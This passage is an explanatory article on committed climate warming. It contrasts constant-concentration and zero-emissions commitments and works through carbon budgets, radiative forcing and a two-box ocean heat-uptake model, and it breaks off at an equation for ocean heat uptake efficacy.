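# Warming in the pipeline and the zero-emissions commitment

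## Emissions, concentrations and the planet's energy balance

"Warming in the pipeline" is a common name for future warming that past greenhouse gas emissions have already made unavoidable, or nearly so. The amount depends on what one assumes about future emissions. For decades, scientists usually estimated it by holding the composition of the atmosphere at its present level, which requires emissions to continue. The zero emissions commitment is instead the change in global temperature after net emissions of carbon dioxide (CO2) stop. In models, it is on average close to zero over the following decades. Fairly simple physics explains why the two estimates differ, namely how CO2 builds up in the air, how it alters the energy flowing to and from space, and how temperature responds.

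### Emissions are a flow, concentration is a stock

People emitted about 42.8 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025, from fossil fuels, cement and changes in land use such as deforestation. Emissions are a flow, measured as an amount per year, while concentration is a stock, the amount in the air at a given moment. Scientists give concentration in parts per million (ppm), the number of CO2 molecules per million molecules of dry air. It rose from about 278 ppm in 1750 to an average of 425.6 ppm in 2025, according to *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026), the latest edition of a yearly survey by an international group of carbon-cycle scientists.

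Sterman, in *Risk Communication on Climate*, explains the difference between emissions and concentration with a bathtub. Emissions are the tap, concentration is the water level, and the drain is everything that removes CO2 from the air. If the tap runs twice as fast as the drain, the level keeps rising even after the tap is turned down by a tenth, only a bit more slowly. Sterman blames much of the public confusion about the urgency of emission cuts on a basic misconception about this relationship, although understanding it requires no calculus or climatology.

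Friedlingstein, O’Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Global Carbon Budget 2025*, keep the accounts for the real bathtub. Slightly rearranged, their equation is:

E_FOS + E_LUC = G_ATM + S_OCEAN + S_LAND + B_IM

The left side of the equation has emissions from fossil fuels and cement (E_FOS) and from land-use change (E_LUC). The right side has the growth of carbon in the air (G_ATM), uptake by the ocean and land (the two S terms, or "sinks"), and a leftover (B_IM) caused by imperfect measurements and models. In the newer edition, emissions for 2025 are 11.7 billion tonnes of carbon, of which 4.4 billion stay in the air, 3.2 billion go into the ocean and 3.6 billion go into the land, leaving 0.5 billion unexplained. A tonne of carbon makes 3.664 tonnes of CO2, and 1 ppm of CO2 in the atmosphere corresponds to 2.124 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 7.8 billion tonnes of CO2.

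The clearest real-world case of emissions falling while the CO2 concentration rose came in 2020, when lockdowns closed factories and emptied roads. *Carbon dioxide levels continue at record levels, despite COVID-19 lockdown* (2020), a release from the UN's weather agency, WMO, put the fall in that year's emissions at 4.2% to 7.5%. It expected CO2 to keep rising, but by 0.08 to 0.23 ppm less than it otherwise would have. A rough calculation gives a similar upper figure. A 7.5% cut in roughly 42 billion tonnes is about 3 billion tonnes, or 0.4 ppm, and the sea and plants would have absorbed half of that, leaving 0.2 ppm. Natural year-to-year swings are several times larger. The concentration rose from 410.5 ppm in 2019 to 413.2 ppm in 2020, and WMO's *Greenhouse Gas Bulletin* (2021) found no discernible effect of the slowdown on the level or its growth rate.

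Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4% drop in fossil emissions and a rise in CO2 concentration to 427.7 ppm. Total emissions nevertheless rose to a record 43.3 billion tonnes because of peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) calculates that total emissions would have fallen to about 42.6 billion tonnes if land-use emissions had stayed at their 2025 level. The concentration would still have risen, because 42.6 billion tonnes is far more than the sinks absorb.

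The ocean takes up CO2 because the gas dissolves in seawater, and the land takes it up because plants grow faster when the air holds more of it. Friedlingstein and colleagues estimate that over 2015–2024, half of all emissions stayed in the air, 29% went into the ocean and 21% into the land. The split between ocean and land is not fully settled. A 2020 WMO release put the ocean's share at 23% and the land's at 29%. Work such as *Emerging climate impact on carbon sinks in a consolidated carbon budget* has since revised the estimate of the land sink substantially downward, and puts the ocean sink 15% above it. Friedlingstein and colleagues also estimate that climate change and variability reduced the land sink by 25% and the ocean sink by 7% over 2015–2024.

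The amount of CO2 that nature absorbs also varies from year to year. Emissions barely changed between 2024 and 2025, but the annual rise in atmospheric CO2 fell from a record 3.7 ppm to 2.1 ppm, mainly because the land recovered from the 2023–24 El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that dries out much of the tropics. Land absorbed more CO2 in 2025 than in any other year on record, and Carbon Brief reports that scientists expect the current El Niño to reduce this uptake again in 2027.

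To hold the concentration of CO2 in the atmosphere steady, people would have to cut emissions until they matched the amount that sinks absorb. At today's rates, that means a cut of roughly half, so people would still emit a great deal of CO2, at least at first.

### Radiative forcing

Sunlight heats the planet, and the planet sheds heat to space as infrared radiation. CO2 absorbs part of that infrared. When the air holds more of it, the radiation that finally escapes comes from higher and colder layers, and colder layers radiate less. More energy then arrives than leaves. Radiative forcing is the size of this push on the energy budget, in watts per square metre (W/m²), before the surface has warmed in response. For CO2 there is a standard shortcut:

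F = 5.35 ln(C/C0)

In the formula F = 5.35 ln(C/C0), F is the forcing, C the concentration of CO2, C0 the concentration at the start, and ln the natural logarithm. The formula appears in the 2001 Working Group I volume of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The constant 5.35 comes from *New estimates of radiative forcing due to well mixed greenhouse gases* by Myhre, Highwood and colleagues (1998). They used three models of how radiation passes through the atmosphere and got a CO2 forcing 15% below the IPCC's earlier figure.

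If CO2 doubles, C/C0 is 2, the logarithm of 2 is 0.693, and F is 3.7 W/m². This holds for any starting concentration. Going from 556 to 1,112 ppm adds the same 3.7 W/m² as going from 278 to 556 ppm, but takes twice as much CO2. Each extra ppm therefore adds a little less forcing than the one before. The simple formula is less accurate at high concentrations. A refined version (Etminan 2016) agrees with the IPCC's value to within 1% for 1750–2011 but gives a forcing about 10% higher at 2,000 ppm.

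The formula gives 2.3 W/m² for the actual rise in CO₂ since 1750, from 278 to 425.6 ppm. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.37 W/m², using a newer method that also counts quick adjustments in the atmosphere, such as in clouds. Adding methane, nitrous oxide and halogenated gases brings the total for long-lived greenhouse gases to 3.58 W/m², and ozone adds another 0.48 W/m².

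Aerosols are tiny airborne particles, many of them from burning fuel that contains sulphur. On balance, they cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. Forster and colleagues estimate aerosol forcing at −0.96 W/m², with a range from −1.58 to −0.40. Aerosols wash out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, so their cooling lasts only while emissions continue. Total human forcing in 2025, including smaller contributions, was 3.10 W/m², and most of the uncertainty in that figure comes from aerosols.

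### The energy balance

A forced planet warms, and a warmer planet radiates more. One line of algebra covers both:

N = F − λT

N is Earth's energy imbalance, the energy absorbed from the sun minus the energy sent back to space, in W/m². F is the forcing. T is the surface warming since pre-industrial times, in °C. λ (lambda) is the extra energy the planet sends to space for each degree of warming, in W/m² per °C. Several feedbacks affect λ. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat; shrinking ice exposes darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight; and clouds change as well. The more these feedbacks amplify the warming, the smaller λ is.

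If CO2 doubled overnight and then stayed at the new level, the forcing would be 3.7 W/m². Nothing would have warmed on the first day, so the energy imbalance N would also be 3.7 W/m². With λ set to 1.2 W/m² per °C, a round number used only for illustration, the planet would radiate an extra 1.2 W/m² after 1°C of warming, and N would fall to 2.5. After 2°C, N would be 1.3. At about 3.1°C, the extra radiation would equal the forcing, N would reach zero, and the warming would end.

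That end point has a name, equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS): the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2 that then stays in place, leaving out slow feedbacks such as changes in the ice sheets. Setting N to zero gives the link between the two quantities:

ECS = 3.7 / λ

Because λ is in the denominator, modest changes in it have a large effect on ECS. A λ of 1.5 gives an ECS of 2.5°C, and a λ of 0.9 gives 4.1°C.

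λ can be estimated roughly from today's climate, but the estimate is no substitute for the fuller methods. Human-caused warming in 2025 was 1.37°C, and IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026), the briefing for policymakers on Forster and colleagues' results, gives an imbalance of 1.12 W/m² averaged over 2013–2025. With a forcing of 3.10 W/m², λ is about 1.4 and ECS about 2.6°C. But the published range for the forcing is 2.35 to 3.83 W/m², which gives an ECS between 1.9 and 4.1°C. The calculation also mixes a single year's forcing with a thirteen-year average of the imbalance, and it assumes that λ stays constant as the planet warms, which is disputed.

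How long the planet takes to reach equilibrium depends mostly on the ocean. Between 1971 and 2018 the ocean took up about 91% of the surplus heat, land 5%, ice 3% and the air 1%. Water stores a great deal of heat for each degree it warms, and currents and mixing carry some of that heat away from the surface. The surface therefore warms slowly, and the imbalance can persist for a very long time after the forcing stops growing.

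### Cumulative CO2 and the carbon budget

Both formulas take the concentration of CO2 as given. To calculate temperature from emissions, researchers use Earth system models, which are climate models that also simulate the exchange of carbon between air, land and ocean. These models can calculate the CO2 concentration that results from a given path of emissions.

Long-term warming from CO2 is close to proportional to the total CO2 ever emitted, a finding that the IPCC's 2021 assessment reaffirmed. Forster and colleagues use a central value of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. Because CO2's warming effect rises with the logarithm of its concentration, each added tonne would be expected to cause less warming. This is roughly offset because, as total emissions grow, the ocean and land absorb a smaller share of them and the ocean becomes less effective at removing heat from the surface.

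If warming follows the running total of CO2 emissions, any temperature limit implies a maximum total, and the part not yet emitted is the carbon budget. In their June 2026 calculation for 1.5°C, Forster and colleagues start with human-caused warming of 1.24°C, the average over 2016–2025. They set aside another 0.10°C for future warming from everything other than CO2, including the loss of aerosol cooling. That leaves 0.16°C, which at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes allows about 360 billion tonnes counted from the middle of that decade. People had already emitted 213 billion of those by the end of 2025, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost reduce the allowance by another 7 billion. After rounding, the budget from the start of 2026 is 130 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, a little more than three years of emissions at the 2025 rate.

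That figure is uncertain. The Global Carbon Project estimated 150 billion tonnes in November 2026, a difference of about half a year's emissions. A larger uncertainty is how far the world will cut methane and other non-CO2 emissions, which can raise or lower the budget by around 200 billion tonnes, more than the entire remaining budget. The budgets for higher temperature limits are larger, and Friedlingstein and colleagues put them at 525 billion tonnes for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C from the start of 2026.

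Forster and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 (likely range 1.1 to 1.7°C). The observed temperature that year was almost the same, at 1.39°C above the 1850–1900 average. Human-caused warming rose at 0.27°C per decade over 2016–2025, which matches the highest rate on record. At that pace, it would reach 1.5°C around 2030.

The budget method also includes a term for the warming that past CO2 emissions would still cause after emissions end. In the central calculation above, that term is zero. Yet the planet is absorbing 1.12 W/m² more than it loses, and a positive imbalance N means further warming for as long as the forcing stays constant. If emissions stopped, the forcing would change, because the ocean and land would keep absorbing CO2 from the air and the cooling from aerosols would fade within weeks. The current imbalance alone therefore does not determine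 how temperature would change after emissions stop.

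## What "committed warming" has meant

Climate scientists have mostly used three assumptions about what people do next, and the same past emissions lead to very different amounts of warming under each.

The constant-concentration commitment is the further warming that would occur if the atmosphere kept its present composition. People would have to cut emissions at once to the level nature can absorb, then keep adjusting them for centuries. They would also have to keep emitting cooling aerosols, because these are part of that composition. The constant-emissions commitment is the warming that would occur if people kept emitting the same amount every year, so that CO2 kept building up. The zero emissions commitment (ZEC) is the change in temperature after emissions stop. The term now usually refers to net CO2 emissions alone, but the IPCC (2007), which set out the three definitions side by side,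 applied it to greenhouse gases in general.

Hare and Meinshausen (2004), in *How Much Warming Are We Committed To*, calculated all three with the same simple climate model, MAGICC, which represents the whole planet with a small set of equations for gases, heat and temperature. They averaged seven runs, each tuned to imitate a different large climate model. In the zero-emissions case, they stopped all human emissions, including aerosols. In 2005, the starting year, the global temperature was 0.8°C above its 1861–1890 level.

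| Commitment | What people do after 2005 | Warming by 2100 | Warming by 2400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant concentration | Cut emissions at once, then adjust them to hold greenhouse gases and aerosols steady | 1.1°C | 1.2°C |
| Constant emissions | Emit the same amount every year | 2.0°C | 4.2°C |
| Zero emissions | Stop all emissions | 0.7°C | 0.4°C |

Past emissions are the same in all three rows, so the 1.3°C gap in 2100 between constant and zero emissions comes entirely from emissions after 2005. Even with constant concentrations, the world is 0.4°C warmer in 2100 than with zero emissions, and 0.8°C warmer in 2400.

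### Where the half a degree came from

The IPCC traces the idea of a warming commitment to three groups who worked independently in 1984, and the word "commitment" to a 1988 paper by the climate scientist V. Ramanathan. The best-known estimates date from 2005.

Wigley (2005), in *The Climate Change Commitment*, started from the energy balance. If the forcing F stays fixed, the planet eventually warms by F × ECS / 3.7, where 3.7 W/m² is the forcing from a doubling of CO2. Subtracting the warming T that has already happened leaves the unrealised warming:

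unrealised warming = (F × ECS / 3.7) − T

Wigley's central values were a forcing of 1.7 W/m², an ECS of 2.6°C and 0.7°C of warming so far. These imply an eventual warming of 1.2°C, of which about 0.5°C had yet to appear.

In principle, that warming takes forever to arrive in full, so Wigley also calculated how it would unfold over time. He ran MAGICC from 2000 to 2400 with the atmosphere fixed at its composition in 2000, varying ECS between 1.5 and 4.5°C and the aerosol forcing between −0.6 and −1.9 W/m². The eventual extra warming ranged from less than 0.2°C to more than 1°C. Reaching the high end requires both a sensitive climate and weak aerosol cooling, because weaker aerosol cooling means a larger total forcing to date. Wigley considered that combination very unlikely. Uncertainty about how fast the ocean mixes heat downward changed the results by at most 7%.

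In Wigley's runs, past changes in the sun and volcanic eruptions, not human emissions, accounted for 64% of the constant-concentration commitment in 2050 and 52% in 2400. This result seldom comes up in later discussion.

With emissions held constant instead, warming by 2400 ranged from about 2°C to almost 6°C and did not level off, because CO2 kept accumulating for a thousand years or more.

In the same issue of *Science*, another team at Wigley's institution, the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, tested constant concentrations in two full climate models, which simulate the air and ocean in three dimensions. The team first simulated the twentieth century, including changes in greenhouse gases, aerosols, sunlight and volcanic dust. They then held the atmosphere's composition at its 2000 level and continued the simulations, running the experiment four times with one model and eight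 times with the other. By 2100 the model with an ECS of 2.1°C had warmed by a further 0.4°C, and the model with an ECS of 2.7°C by 0.6°C. For comparison, the world had warmed by about 0.6°C over the twentieth century. The simulated warming was showing signs of levelling off by the end of the runs.

James Hansen and colleagues reached a similar figure from measurements of the ocean. *Planetary energy imbalance?* (2005), a post by one of Hansen's co-authors on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, describes the method. They ran a climate model five times and compared the heat building up in its ocean with observations from satellites and floats. The average imbalance over 1993–2003 was about 0.60 W/m² in both the model and the observations, and the model gave 0.85 W/m² for the present. With that model's ECS of 2.7°C, this leaves 0.85 × 2.7 / 3.7, or about 0.6°C, of warming still to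 come if the forcing does not change.

In 2007, the IPCC averaged results from many more models, including several results that Meehl and colleagues had published in 2005. With the composition of the atmosphere held at its 2000 level, the simulated world was on average about 0.6°C warmer in the 2090s than in 1980–1999, with a likely range of 0.3 to 0.9°C. Modellers also ran simulations in which they held the composition constant from 2100, after CO2 had reached about 550 or 700 ppm. In both cases, the simulated world warmed by roughly another 0.5°C over the following century and much less after that.

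A one-line formula, a simple model, measurements of ocean heat and a set of full climate models all gave about half a degree. The figure was sound for an atmosphere whose composition stays fixed. Later work on zero emissions does not contradict it, because the forcing never falls in any of the four earlier calculations.

### What it takes to hold the concentration steady

"Constant concentration" can easily sound like a world that has stopped polluting. The carbon accounts for 2025 in *Global Carbon Budget 2026* give an idea of how far from that it is. Of the 11.7 billion tonnes of carbon that people emitted, 4.4 billion stayed in the air. If they had emitted that much less, and the ocean and land had absorbed the same amount as they did, the concentration would not have changed:

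11.7 − 4.4 = 7.3 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 27 billion tonnes of CO2

The estimates of the ocean and land sinks, which come largely from models, instead add up to 6.8 billion tonnes of carbon, or 25 billion tonnes of CO2. The difference is the unexplained part of the budget. By either estimate, people could have emitted around 60% of what they did without raising the level of CO2.

But land absorbed an exceptionally large amount of carbon in 2025. In 2024, carbon in the air grew by 8.0 billion tonnes on nearly the same emissions, so keeping the level steady would have required cutting emissions by roughly 70%, to about 13 billion tonnes of CO2. The average over 2015–2024, when half of all emissions stayed in the air, is a better guide than either year. On that average, emissions of about 21 billion tonnes of CO2 a year would keep the level steady. That is more than half of the 38.2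 billion tonnes that the Global Carbon Project projects from fossil sources in 2026.

Gavin Schmidt (2010), in *Climate change commitments*, wrote that holding atmospheric carbon dioxide at a fixed concentration would require cutting emissions by 60 to 70% immediately and continuing to cut them afterwards. The further cuts would be needed because the ocean surface and plants gradually come into balance with the carbon dioxide in the air and absorb less of it.

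To hold the CO2 concentration constant, people would have to keep emitting 21 billion tonnes a year, or 210 billion tonnes a decade. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that would cause about 0.1°C of warming per decade. The IPCC's models, with their atmospheric composition fixed in 2000, also warmed by about 0.1°C per decade over the first two decades of the century. The comparison is rough, because the sinks were smaller in 2000 and the models also held methane, aerosols and everything else constant. Still, it suggests that the warming "in the pipeline" is about as large as the warming expected from these continuing emissions. It is equally fair to attribute this warming to the slow ocean, which causes the delay, or to the emissions, which keep the forcing from falling while the surface catches up.

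### How the figure came to describe past emissions

Wigley called the assumption "clearly unrealistic, even as an extreme case", meaning that it was too optimistic. Nobody could cut emissions fast enough to hold the atmosphere's composition at its 2000 level, so he treated the result as an extreme lower limit on climate change over the next few centuries, and wrote that inertia alone guaranteed more warming. He did not calculate a zero-emissions case. This can mislead, because a reader who learns that even an impossible effort leaves another half a degree of warming will naturally conclude that past emissions have already caused it.

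Other wording was also easy to misread. According to a caption in the IPCC's *Climate Change 2001* (2001), temperature keeps rising for a century or more "after CO2 emissions are reduced and atmospheric concentrations stabilize". This is correct for a cut just deep enough to stabilise the concentration, but readers could easily take it to apply to any emission cut. RealClimate described Hansen's 0.5 to 0.7°C as coming "regardless of future emission increases". Strictly, the phrase covers only a future in which emissions rise, but readers may not notice that it leaves out one in which they fall to zero.

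Part of the cause was that modellers used to represent an end to emissions by holding atmospheric CO2 constant, which left out the carbon that the ocean and land would go on absorbing. At least some doctoral students in the early 1990s learned the constant-CO2 result as what would happen if people gave up fossil fuels: the surface would keep warming for 30 years or more, because the ocean is slow to warm. The ocean does warm slowly, but it also takes up CO2, which the lesson omitted.

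The better account was already available deep in the IPCC's 2007 report. The IPCC warned against confusing its commitment figures with "unavoidable climate change". It expected the actual change over the next half century to be greater than those figures, because nobody can hold the forcing constant immediately. In the very long run the change could be smaller, because the forcing might fall below its level at the time. The report also included runs of five simplified climate models in which emissions fell to zero in 2100, and correctly presented them as the commitment due to past emissions. The IPCC's 2013 report gave the 0.6°C figure again, labelled as the commitment to current concentrations.

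Even people who knew climate models well could find the zero-emissions result hard to believe. Steve Easterbrook, a computer scientist, commented under Schmidt's 2010 post that a flat temperature curve after emissions stop did not sound right. He reasoned that CO2 would stay above its pre-industrial level for decades, so the stronger greenhouse effect would go on warming the planet. This argument overlooks the λT term in the energy balance N = F − λT. A positive forcing F causes further warming only while it is larger than λT, and if F shrinks while T stays constant, the gap closes. Later, *how big is the climate change deficit* (2013), on Easterbrook's own blog, explained the point clearly and noted that the experiments most people knew were the constant-composition ones.

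### The correction

Hare and Meinshausen had identified the problem in October 2004, five months before Wigley's paper appeared, and their study appeared in a journal in 2006. They wrote that constant forcing, which people sometimes took as a lower limit on future warming, is not obviously one, because low emissions in the twenty-second century and beyond could bring the forcing below its present level. They also criticized the constant-emissions measure, because nothing commits humanity to emitting at today's rate.

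Hare and Meinshausen called their zero-emissions case the "geophysical" commitment because it includes only the planet's physics and chemistry, with no assumption about how fast economies can change. They also tested the effect of delay by taking a scenario of growing emissions and cutting all emissions to zero at starting dates ten years apart, from 2001 to 2051. Each decade of delay made the world 0.2 to 0.3°C warmer in 2100.

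Hare and Meinshausen did not expect anyone to stop emitting overnight, short of a global catastrophe. For policy, they preferred a fourth measure, the warming under the deepest emission cuts that look feasible, which gave 1.5 to 2.1°C by 2100. This is closer to what most people want to know when they ask how much warming is unavoidable. Its weakness is that it depends on judgements about what is technically, economically and politically possible. They admitted that the models behind those judgements left out many ways of cutting emissions.

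Matthews and Weaver (2010) argued in *Committed climate warming* that it is an "incorrect interpretation of climate science" to believe the climate's inertia makes further warming unavoidable. If people eliminated CO2 emissions, temperatures would quickly stabilise or even fall. Future warming therefore comes from the inertia of societies and economies, and is "only as inevitable as future emissions".

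Their argument drew two objections that still matter. Schmidt accepted the logic but thought it changed little in practice. The world was nowhere near making the cuts needed to stabilise concentrations, let alone reach zero emissions, so in every realistic scenario it would keep warming and people would have to adapt, whichever kind of inertia caused the warming.

The other objection concerned aerosols. The climate scientist Alan Robock, commenting on the post, expected about 0.5°C of warming if all emissions stopped, because aerosols cool the climate and would soon wash out of the air. Another commenter, Bart Verheggen, thought that setting CO2 emissions to zero while aerosol emissions continued was as arbitrary as holding concentrations constant. Replying to a similar comment, Schmidt called it a very good point that Matthews and Weaver had almost certainly not assessed. Verheggen was right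 that a CO2-only figure also depends on an assumption, but this does not justify the old reading, because the constant-concentration figure keeps the aerosols in place as well.

Schmidt's objection holds for someone planning flood defences or hospital cooling for the next couple of decades. It is weaker for someone deciding whether to cut emissions, since people who believe the next half a degree is already unavoidable have less reason to try to prevent it. Climate Central (2013), a news organisation, reported that policymakers had repeatedly cited a related finding to justify delay. The finding, from a 2010 US National Research Council report, was that the warming to date was essentially irreversible for about 1,000 years.

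Matthews and Solomon (2013) addressed both misunderstandings in *Irreversible Does Not Mean Unavoidable*. Temperature would keep rising if concentrations were held fixed, but neither this "warming in the pipeline" nor the persistence of past warming makes further warming inevitable if emissions fall fast enough.

Human-caused warming was about 1.4°C in 2025. Aerosols and other gases aside, the temperature would stay near that level for centuries if CO2 emissions stopped, so this warming is irreversible on any timescale that matters to people now alive. Warming of 1.6°C would still be avoidable, because reaching it would take further emissions. RealClimate made much the same distinction in 2009, between "irreversible" and "unstoppable": "One means no turning back, while the other means no slowing down."

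### The case for the older measure

The constant-concentration commitment is still worth calculating, mainly because it isolates the planet's response to heat, so long as nobody presents it as the effect of past emissions alone. After CO2 emissions stop, the slow warming of the ocean pushes surface temperature up while the removal of CO2 from the air pulls it down. A total near zero could come from two large effects or two small ones, and errors in both could cancel unnoticed. Fixing the concentration removes the carbon cycle from the calculation, so any further warming depends on the forcing, the climate feedbacks and the rate at which the ocean takes up heat. This let Wigley change the ocean mixing in his model and see directly that it hardly affected the result.

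The measure also remains useful as a cautious minimum for warming over the next few decades because, as the IPCC noted, actual warming will almost certainly be greater.

Scientists can check estimates of unrealised warming against observations, because this warming follows from Earth's energy imbalance and the climate sensitivity, and floats and satellites measure how much heat the ocean is gaining. No equivalent measurement exists for the zero emissions commitment because people have never stopped emitting, so researchers have to rely on models of both heat and carbon.

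## Ocean heat uptake and unrealised warming

If the composition of the atmosphere stayed fixed, the surface would keep warming because the ocean has not yet fully warmed in response. Estimates of this unrealised warming leave out the fall in CO2 that would occur if emissions stopped.

### A model with two boxes

Wind and waves keep the top of the ocean stirred, so it warms within years. Far more water lies below, and it warms only as currents and mixing carry heat down. The simplest model that captures both divides the climate into two boxes, one for the air, land and upper ocean and one for the deep ocean:

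C_U × dT/dt = F − λT − γ(T − T_D)

C_D × dT_D/dt = γ(T − T_D)

T is the surface warming, T_D is the warming of the deep ocean, and dT/dt and dT_D/dt are their rates of warming in °C per year. F − λT is the energy imbalance N. The last term is the heat that passes from the upper box to the lower one, and γ is the amount that passes per degree of difference between T and T_D. C_U and C_D are the heat capacities of the upper and lower boxes, the amounts of heat required to warm each by 1°C.

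Geoffroy, Saint-Martin and colleagues (2012), in *Transient climate response in a two-box energy-balance model. Part I*, fitted these equations to simulations from twelve full climate models in which CO2 quadruples at once, then checked the result against simulations in which it rises by 1% a year. The two-box model matched the full models closely, though it was slightly too warm for a few of them. On average, λ was 1.11 and γ was 0.7 W/m² per °C. C_U was 7.7, so a steady surplus of 1 W/m² would warm the upper box by 1°C in 7.7 years. C_D was 106, so the same surplus would take 106 years to warm the lower box by 1°C. These capacities correspond to about 80 metres and 1,100 metres of ocean water.

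With these averages, the equations give the following response if CO2 doubles overnight and the forcing then stays at 3.7 W/m².

| Years after doubling | Surface warming | Deep-ocean warming | Energy imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0°C | 0°C | 3.7 W/m² |
| 1 | 0.4°C | 0.0°C | 3.2 W/m² |
| 5 | 1.4°C | 0.0°C | 2.1 W/m² |
| 10 | 1.9°C | 0.1°C | 1.6 W/m² |
| 20 | 2.1°C | 0.2°C | 1.4 W/m² |
| 100 | 2.4°C | 1.1°C | 1.0 W/m² |
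| 500 | 3.2°C | 2.9°C | 0.2 W/m² |
| Eventually | 3.3°C | 3.3°C | 0 W/m² |

At first, nearly all the surplus heat goes into the small upper box, which warms by almost half a degree a year. By year 10, the warmer surface sends an extra 2.1 W/m² to space and loses another 1.2 W/m² to the deep ocean. Only 0.4 W/m² of the original 3.7 remains to warm the upper box. By year 20, almost none remains, and the surface can warm only as fast as the deep ocean does. The planet is still gaining 1.4 W/m², but nearly all of it goes into the deep ocean.

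The surface temperature is therefore the sum of a fast response and a slow one:

T = (F/λ) × [1 − 0.6e^(−t/4) − 0.4e^(−t/250)]

About 60% of the eventual warming arrives on a timescale of 4 years and the other 40% on one of 250 years. The slow timescale is much less certain than the fast one. Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment*, give typical ranges of 3 to 8 years for the fast timescale and 200 to 600 years for the slow one. Full models take closer to a thousand years to reach equilibrium, so the slow component describes the first few centuries well but the final approach to equilibrium less well.

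In this experiment, the deep ocean cools the surface by drawing heat from it. As the deep water warms, it draws less heat, so the surface warms further. Heat never flows back up, so the energy for the remaining warming comes from sunlight that has yet to arrive, not from heat stored in the ocean.

### From the imbalance to a temperature

Real forcing has grown over many decades, so the fast response has had time to keep up. In a standard test, CO2 rises by 1% a year and doubles after about 70 years. With the same average values, the surface has then warmed by 2.0°C out of an eventual 3.3°C. The realised warming fraction, which is the share of the equilibrium warming reached so far, is about 0.6. If the forcing stops growing at year 70, the surface warms by another 0.3°C within 50 years and 0.5°C within 100. The remaining 0.8°C takes many centuries. The warming in the first century agrees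 well with the half a degree that the IPCC's models gave when modellers held the atmosphere's composition constant from 2100.

Nobody needs to know the history of the forcing to estimate the gap. Wigley's formula for unrealised warming, F/λ − T in these symbols, reduces to a single ratio:

unrealised warming = F/λ − T = (F − λT)/λ = N/λ

This equals N × ECS / 3.7. An imbalance of 1 W/m² implies about 0.5°C of unrealised warming if the ECS is 2°C and 0.8°C if it is 3°C. At 4.8°C, the value Hansen, Sato and colleagues (2023) defend in *Global warming in the pipeline*, it implies 1.3°C. The measured average imbalance for 2013–2025 was 1.12 W/m², which raises each figure by about 12%.

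These are eventual amounts. At the pace of the 70-year example, only about two-fifths of the unrealised warming would appear in the first century. Hansen, Sato and colleagues expect much more of this warming than most climate scientists do, but they state that equilibrium warming is not committed warming and that a rapid phase-out of greenhouse gas emissions would prevent most of it.

### Why a sensitive climate responds slowly

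Hansen, Russell and colleagues used simple models in *Climate Response Times* (1985) to argue that a more sensitive climate eventually warms more and takes longer to reach its final temperature.

Suppose first that the ocean had only its upper layer. Just after CO2 doubles, T is zero and the layer warms at a rate of F/C_U, whatever λ is. Most feedbacks respond to warming that has already happened, so they do not affect this initial rate. A smaller λ means that the surface must warm further before the extra radiation to space matches the forcing. The response time is C_U/λ, so doubling the sensitivity, which halves λ, doubles the response time.

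The deep ocean strengthens the effect, because heat reaches more water as time passes. If heat spreads downward by diffusion, the depth it reaches grows with the square root of time. The response time is then proportional to the sensitivity multiplied by the square root of the response time, which means it is proportional to the square of the sensitivity.

Two early climate models fit this rule well. Hansen's model from the early 1980s had an ECS of 4°C and took about a century to reach 63% of its final warming. The only other published model with a three-dimensional ocean had an ECS of 2°C and took 25 years. Hansen's model was twice as sensitive and took about four times as long, but the models also differed in other ways, so the exact match is partly luck.

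In the two-box model, too, the surface takes longer to approach its final warming when the ECS is higher. With the ocean values above, it reaches 63% of its final warming after 6 years if the ECS is 2°C, 15 years if it is 3°C, and 86 years if it is 4.8°C. The time increases so much because the fast response supplies about 70% of the final warming at an ECS of 2°C but only half at 4.8°C, and the rest comes only as the deep ocean warms.

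This makes it hard to estimate sensitivity from early warming. One year after a sudden doubling of CO₂, worlds with an ECS of 2°C and 4.8°C have warmed by 0.41°C and 0.44°C. The figures are 1.4°C and 2.2°C after ten years, and 1.6°C and 3.1°C after a century. Even after ten years, the difference in sensitivity would be hard to detect in practice. The more sensitive world has warmed about one and a half times as much, but the top of the published range for today's forcing is also about 1.6 times the bottom, so a sensitive climate under weak forcing can warm about as much as a less sensitive one under strong forcing.

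Neglecting this dependence can badly bias an estimate of sensitivity. The 1983 US National Academy of Sciences report *Changing Climate* assumed that the ocean delays warming by 15 years regardless of sensitivity. It concluded from the modest warming observed until then that the ECS was near or below 1.5°C, the bottom of the accepted range at the time. Hansen and his co-authors attribute this low estimate to the fixed delay. If a more sensitive climate responds more slowly, modest early warming is weak evidence against high sensitivity.

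In 1985, Hansen and colleagues concluded that if the ECS was 3°C or more, most of the warming expected from gases already in the air had probably not yet happened. They thought this undermined a policy of "wait and see". Newer ocean values suggest that less of the warming is delayed. In the two-box model, after 70 years of steadily growing forcing, the realised warming fraction is 0.73 for an ECS of 2°C, 0.64 for 3°C and 0.52 for 4.8°C. Their objection to waiting still applies, because CO2 emissions continue while people wait to infer the sensitivity from the temperature record.

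### When the feedbacks themselves change

The formula N/λ assumes that λ has the same value now as it will have at equilibrium, but λ probably is not constant, because it depends on where the warming occurs. If it were constant, today's energy balance, which gives an ECS between 1.9 and 4.1°C, would appear to be evidence against a value as high as 4.8°C.

Ocean heat uptake is one reason Earth's energy imbalance is smaller than the remaining warming would suggest. The deep ocean takes up heat mainly in the North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean, which slows surface warming there. In most models, a degree of warming in these regions increases heat loss to space less than a degree of warming elsewhere does. While these regions lag, the planet therefore sheds more heat per degree of warming than it will later.

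Modellers represent this with a number called the efficacy of ocean heat uptake, ε (epsilon). It multiplies the heat-exchange term in the first equation:

C_U × dT/dt = F − λT − εγ(T − T_D)

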